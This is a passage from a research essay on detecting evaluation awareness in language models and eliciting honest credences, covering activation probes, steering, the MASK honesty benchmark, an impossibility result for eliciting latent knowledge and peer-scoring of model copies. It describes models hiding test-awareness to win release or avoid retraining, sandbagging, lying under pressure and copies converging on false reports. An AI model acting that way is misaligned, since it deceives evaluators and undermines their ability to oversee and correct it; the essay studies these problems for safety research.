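Any calibration score will be the same for all three models, because it depends only on the reports and the outcomes, which are identical. A correction curve would turn every 10% into 60% and make all three perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't recover the information the second model has. Reports that differ systematically between tests and real sessions show that a model has information about which is which, but the absence of a difference doesn't show that it lacks that information.

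### What a model could gain

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, say that a model might behave differently in a test to improve its chances of release or to avoid further training that would change its abilities or values. Both aims are also reasons to hide that it has noticed the test, because engineers who learn this will trust its good behaviour less and make the next test more realistic.

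A proper scoring rule may be too weak to outweigh a model's incentive to understate its belief that it is being tested. Suppose a model is 90% sure that it is in a test, and that engineers will trust its behaviour only if it reports 10% or less. Reporting 10% adds (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64 to its expected Brier penalty. The engineers' trust benefits the model only if the session is a test, so the model gains by understating if that trust is worth more than 0.64/0.9, or about 0.71 points.

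A model can also learn to leave a belief unstated without any such plan. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained on reasoning with all remarks about being tested removed. After training, the model made far fewer such remarks but still reacted to the signs of a test.

### Reading a distinction from activations

Researchers can bypass the model's report by examining its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. Nguyen and colleagues did this with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In their simplest method, they asked the model whether it was aware of being evaluated and supplied the answer "yes" in some cases and "no" in others. The average difference between the activations for the two answers gives a direction that serves as a probe. A new prompt scores as more test-like the further its activations lie along that direction.

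For each of six sets of examples, the researchers built a probe in every one of the model's 80 layers and kept the best one. On the "stages" task, the six probes they kept had AUROCs from 0.642 to 0.829. These figures are probably a little high, since the researchers chose the layers using the same task. The probe that carried over best to other data scored 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for the length of the prompt and 0.598 for its number of special characters. Across four sets of deception tests, this probe classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts as test-like.

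*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* extends the method to six open-weight models. The researchers built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in wording such as "You are talking to a real user" or "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They then tested the probes on real users' prompts and on prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. In all six models, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7, while random directions stayed near 0.5.

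The same models almost never mentioned being tested. The table shows how many of each model's 3,000 outputs contained any hint that the model was aware of being tested, and how many stated it explicitly.

| Model | Any hint | Explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.43% | 0.17% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.27% | 0.10% |
| Olmo3-7B | 3.23% | 0.20% |
| Olmo3-32B | 6.10% | 0.13% |
| Gemma4-31B | 1.30% | 0.10% |
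| Nemotron3-49B | 0.17% | 0.07% |

GPT-5.4 scored the outputs, with instructions to choose the lower category when in doubt. When it scored them from 0 to 100 with looser instructions, it found some awareness in 58% of Olmo3-7B's outputs and 60% of Olmo3-32B's. But most of what it counted as awareness was reasoning about the assigned role. The researchers read 80 outputs that had scored zero under the strict instructions and at least 75 under the looser ones, and only four mentioned a test.

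How test-like the probe ranked a prompt correlated only weakly with whether the models mentioned a test. The correlation was at most 0.19 in any layer, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. The models may recognise tests without saying so, or the probe may measure something other than recognition.

A newer model can also mention tests less often even when it is better at recognizing them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two versions of Claude Opus. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Unprompted mentions of tests fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

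### A belief or a correlated feature

Tests usually look different from ordinary requests, so a probe meant to detect tests could succeed by detecting features of their format, such as multiple-choice options. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, checked this by varying the format and the purpose of prompts separately. She trained one probe on the usual data, benchmark questions and real users' chats. She trained a second on the same data plus conversational test items and users' requests rewritten as benchmark questions. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

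| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test items | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' chats | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe was detecting the format. The second probe did much better, but it may have learned to recognise the dialogue dataset that supplied the conversational test items. Neither result shows what the model believed. A model that reads a student's question in exam format might sincerely believe it is a test. The usual probe would then identify the model's belief correctly, even though it misclassified the question. To check a probe for beliefs, researchers need to know what the model thought of each prompt, and they can't infer that from the prompt's origin.

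*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* tries to supply this missing label. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that put the sign § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. The trained model used the sign in 99.7% of its answers to a well-known exam benchmark and in 14.8% of its answers to real users' prompts. When told in its instructions that the session was not an evaluation, it used the sign in 1% or less of its answers on every set of prompts.

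They then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before the model wrote it. The best ordinary probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four sets of prompts. The best results were 0.717 for a method that translates activations into likely words and 0.632 for a second model that answers questions about activations. A probe of the same kind as in the study of six models scored 0.485, no better than guessing, although its AUROC had looked respectable when the labels came from the source of the prompts.

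The sign is an imperfect label too. It appeared mainly on exam-like questions and rarely on harmful requests, where the original model had more often remarked on the intentions behind the request. It was also rare in tasks with tools, even when the model was told it was being evaluated. The experiment covers only one model, and the researchers fitted the probes before the training that introduced the sign.

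Another check is to change the model's activations, since a belief should affect what the model does. In the study of six models, the researchers pushed activations towards the "evaluation" end of the probe's direction in four of the models. In the three with clear results, this increased talk about tests by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Pushing along the probe's direction restored less than 5% of the lost accuracy, whereas a sentence in the prompt about being deployed restored 83%. They also tried directions from another method, each labelled with what it seems to represent. One labelled as Japanese emoticons restored about 21%, close to the best result of 25%, so a change in behaviour is weak evidence that a direction represents what its label suggests.

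In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Anthropic researchers Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They applied this to 50 random points in each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as aware of being tested if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5% of responses were aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten Claude never mentioned a test. Two of 50 real coding sessions (4%) were also counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

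The descriptions can contain false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the measure moved in the right direction. It fell or stayed level when they made prompts more realistic, and it rose when they pushed the model's activations towards a prompt about being tested. They warn that the percentages are not credences. The choice to count any one of 50 points is arbitrary, and on a test involving blackmail the method found less awareness than Claude expressed openly. They regard the model's true belief as unobservable and recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

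### Answers with and without pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, test a model's honesty without needing access to its activations. They ask the model about a fact neutrally and treat its answer as its belief. Then they put it in a situation that gives it a reason to state something false, such as writing a press statement for a client. They ask the neutral question three times, add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no, and record that the model has no belief if the answers conflict. Another model turns each reply into a definite answer so that a program can compare them.

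One of their statements is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, which is true.

| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | Yes | Accurate and honest |
| No, no, no | No | Inaccurate but honest |
| Yes, yes, yes | No | Accurate, but a lie |
| No, no, no | Yes | Inaccurate, and a lie that happens to be true |
| Yes, no, yes | Either | No belief |

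The method therefore separates all three failures, at least on questions of this kind. Ren and colleagues applied it to 30 models with about 1,500 examples. The ten models whose lying rates they list, all from early 2025 or before, lied in 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63.0% (Grok 2) of cases. In the families they compared, models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but were less honest (−0.60), so accuracy and honesty need separate measures. The automatic results agreed with hand-labelled ones in 86.4% of 150 sampled examples, so small differences between models mean little.

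The weak point is the neutral question, because a model that gives the same false answer with and without pressure counts as honest but mistaken, even if it is lying both times. This matters little for poverty rates, which a model has no obvious reason to misstate to someone who merely asks. It matters more when the question is whether the model is being tested, because any reasons for hiding the answer remain under neutral wording. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that one of MASK's six kinds of example has no belief question, because the instructions give the model the relevant facts. Evaluators could similarly tell a model that a session is a test and then check whether it denies this to someone else. That would show whether the model is willing to lie about tests, but not whether it recognises them unaided.

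Self-locating questions are harder to test this way. The poverty rate is the same in MASK's neutral and pressured prompts, but "Is this session a test?" is about a different session each time, and the pressuring prompt is itself evidence about the answer. A model could honestly say 20% in one session and 70% in the other. Evaluators would have to ask about the same thing both times, such as a particular transcript or a session an auditor picks at random. They would also need enough neutral answers to know how much the probability varies without pressure. If it ranges from 15% to 40%, a pressured answer of 20% doesn't show whether the pressure had any effect.

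### Reports, behaviour and changed incentives

Evaluators can also look at how a model behaves when nobody asks what it believes. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models trained to write code in a slightly different style when a task looks like an evaluation. They resampled the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of being tested, and the difference in style remained. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed that signs of an evaluation were still affecting the code.

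A difference in behaviour can show that a model distinguishes two situations, but it doesn't give a probability. As with a probe, the model may also be reacting to the format of a task without forming any view about who set it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that the plausibility of the task affected awareness more than the realism of the surrounding scenario. Evaluators who compare behaviour in tests and real use should therefore match the tasks as well as the settings.

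Evaluators can narrow down a model's credence by offering it bets. For example, a model could choose between one point if a given transcript is a test and three points if it is real. If it maximizes expected points, it should choose the first option only when its credence in a test is above 75%, and bets with other stakes would narrow the range further. A model that reports 10% but chooses the first option has contradicted itself, but its choice isn't necessarily more honest than its report. A model that is hiding its belief can choose to match its false report, and one that values points more in tests than in real use will choose "test" too often.

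A direct way to test whether a stated probability is honest is to change the model's incentives. Suppose a model says a transcript is 70% likely to be a test when it expects no consequences, but 30% likely when it learns that engineers will rewrite any test rated above 50%. The transcript hasn't changed, so at least one of the numbers isn't the model's credence, although a risk-averse model that hedges would also shift its answer. If the number stays the same, the model may be honest, it may not believe in the consequences, or it may be telling the same lie both times. EvalDetectBench assumes, without testing it, that judges answer honestly. It would be convenient for this experiment because its transcripts are fixed and evaluators know where they came from.

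### Why feedback on answers can't guarantee honesty

A developer might try to train dishonesty away by rewarding correct answers, instead of detecting it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that this can't be guaranteed to work. They represent the world as a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which variables cause which. Some variables are latent, meaning hidden from the developer. The AI system sees certain variables, receives a question about one of them and gives an answer. The developer's feedback can depend only on what the developer sees.

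They define an answer as truthful if it is correct, and as honest if it is the value the system considers most likely. An honest answer can therefore be wrong, as when a football referee trusts an assistant who is right 99% of the time and the assistant makes a mistake. But if a system is capable enough and has enough information to identify the right answer, its best guess is always correct, so an answer is honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding truthful answers then also rewards honesty, at least in the situations that training covers.

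The difficulty is what happens elsewhere. Suppose a developer rewards a model for saying correctly whether sessions are tests. The developer set up the tests, so the feedback is perfect. Two models could emerge:

1. The honest model says what it thinks is true.
2. The evaluation simulator says what the developer would judge to be true.

The honest model and the simulator give the same answers throughout training and receive the same reward. Later, a stranger runs each model in a test so realistic that the developer would think it was real after looking at the session. Both models recognize the test. The honest model says it is a test, while the simulator says the session is real.

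The main theorem generalises this example. Suppose the developer's judgements are never wrong in training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. If the training method doesn't favour any of the systems that perform perfectly in training over the others, it may produce the simulator. The theorem gives no probability for this outcome, so it doesn't show that simulators are likely. A companion theorem shows that if the developer makes errors during training that follow a learnable pattern, every system that is fully capable at earning the reward is a simulator, because repeating the errors earns more reward than answering honestly.

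Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and the developer divide the world into the same variables, that the system is never mistaken about what it observes, and that it answers with a single best guess instead of a probability. Their results about capable systems and about learnable errors also require that an answer affects only the reward. This excludes cases such as a developer using a model's answer to decide whether to release it.

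Since the main theorem has explicit conditions, one can ask which of them a developer could avoid:

- The feedback could depend on more than behaviour, for example on a reading of the model's activations. This needs a probe that really finds beliefs, and the results above are not encouraging.
- The training method might favour honest systems over simulators with equal rewards, perhaps because honesty is simpler to learn. Nobody has shown that it does.
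- The developer could widen the training to include every situation in which its judgement would fail. Better instruments help here, as when a telescope let astronomers observe Neptune after they had inferred it from the orbit of Uranus. But some facts will always remain out of sight.

Or a developer could settle for honesty that is probable instead of certain, which the theorem allows.

Proper scoring rules don't avoid the problem. As Friedl and colleagues explain, a scoring rule takes the forecaster's goals as given and uses a real payment each time to make honesty the best choice in a particular situation. But training has to shape the goals themselves, so that the system is honest later, when nobody scores it.

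### Scoring copies against each other

An evaluator who never learns the truth about a session might still ask many copies the question and score each answer against the others. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) shows that a scheme of this kind can work for forecasters who each know something different.

Rewarding people for agreeing does not make them report honestly. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 50%, and each of two forecasters gets a private clue that is right 70% of the time. If your clue points to yes, your credence is 70%. But the other forecaster's clue agrees with yours only 58% of the time, so you expect their honest report to average 0.58 × 70% + 0.42 × 30% = 53.2%. If a logarithmic score rewards you for matching them, your best report is 53.2%. If they will see your report before giving theirs, you can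 instead gain by exaggerating, because that makes them more certain, and confident forecasts that roughly agree can score better than uncertain ones that agree exactly.

Srinivasan and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each forecaster with somebody who knows much more. Forecasters report one after another, and each sees all the earlier reports as well as a private clue. After every report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecast, r, then stands in for the truth. A forecaster who moved the probability from q₀ to q receives

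r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)),

which is the expected improvement in the logarithmic score if the event's probability is r. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, so everyone whose payment depends on r has enough later reports between their own and the last one. As the number of later clues grows, the final forecast comes to depend almost entirely on the truth, and a single report can hardly influence it. With clues that are right 70% of the time, Srinivasan and colleagues' bound on the difference between a forecaster's credence and the final forecast they expect is 20 percentage points after 10 further clues, and 0.6 points after 50.

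They prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium: if everyone else is honest, each forecaster does best to be honest too. The proof assumes that:

1. the forecasters are rational and risk-neutral;
2. they share the same prior;
3. different clues lead to different credences;
4. the clues are independent of each other once the truth is fixed;
5. every clue carries at least a minimum of information, and none is close to conclusive.

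Identical copies violate the fourth assumption completely. They all have the same clue, so the thousandth copy knows nothing the first didn't, and its report can't substitute for the truth. Suppose 1,000 copies each have 90% credence that they are in a test, and the market opens at 50%. The table shows the results if they all give the same report, first when each copy's penalty is its logarithmic score against another copy's forecast, and then in the market.

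| Report from every copy | Penalty when paid to agree | Market payment to the first copy | Market payment to each later copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (honest) | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.056 | 0.637 | 0 |

Copies that all report 10% score exactly as well as copies that all honestly report 90%, and copies that all report 1% score better. Each of these shared reports is also stable, because a copy that expects the others to give it loses by giving any other. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that their market has uninformative equilibria, in which everyone gives the same report whatever they know. They consider these less plausible, because forecasters who never improve on each other's reports earn nothing. That argument is weak for identical copies, because all but the first earn nothing even when they are honest.

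Copies of one model can reach a false consensus without communicating, because they reason alike, whereas people would have to arrange one. If the copies are rewarded for agreeing, a causal decision theorist gives whatever answer it expects from the others. An evidential decision theorist expects the others to match its own choice, so it reports 0% or 100%, whatever it believes. Even when every copy is sincere, their agreement is little evidence that they are right, because 1,000 copies can all report the same mistaken belief.

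An evaluator could do better by comparing the copies' reports with those of someone who has different evidence, such as an auditor who can see the server logs. A different model would be less useful, because models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes. The evaluator could also find out the truth for a random sample of sessions and score only those, as long as every copy has the same chance of selection and optimizes only its own score.

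Expecting to be paid according to the real outcome may do more to keep people's reports honest than actually being paid that way. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices, which turned out to have predicted about 75% of the outcomes correctly. The review doesn't count this as a success for markets designed to pay out on their own prices, because the traders had believed that the real results would decide their payments.
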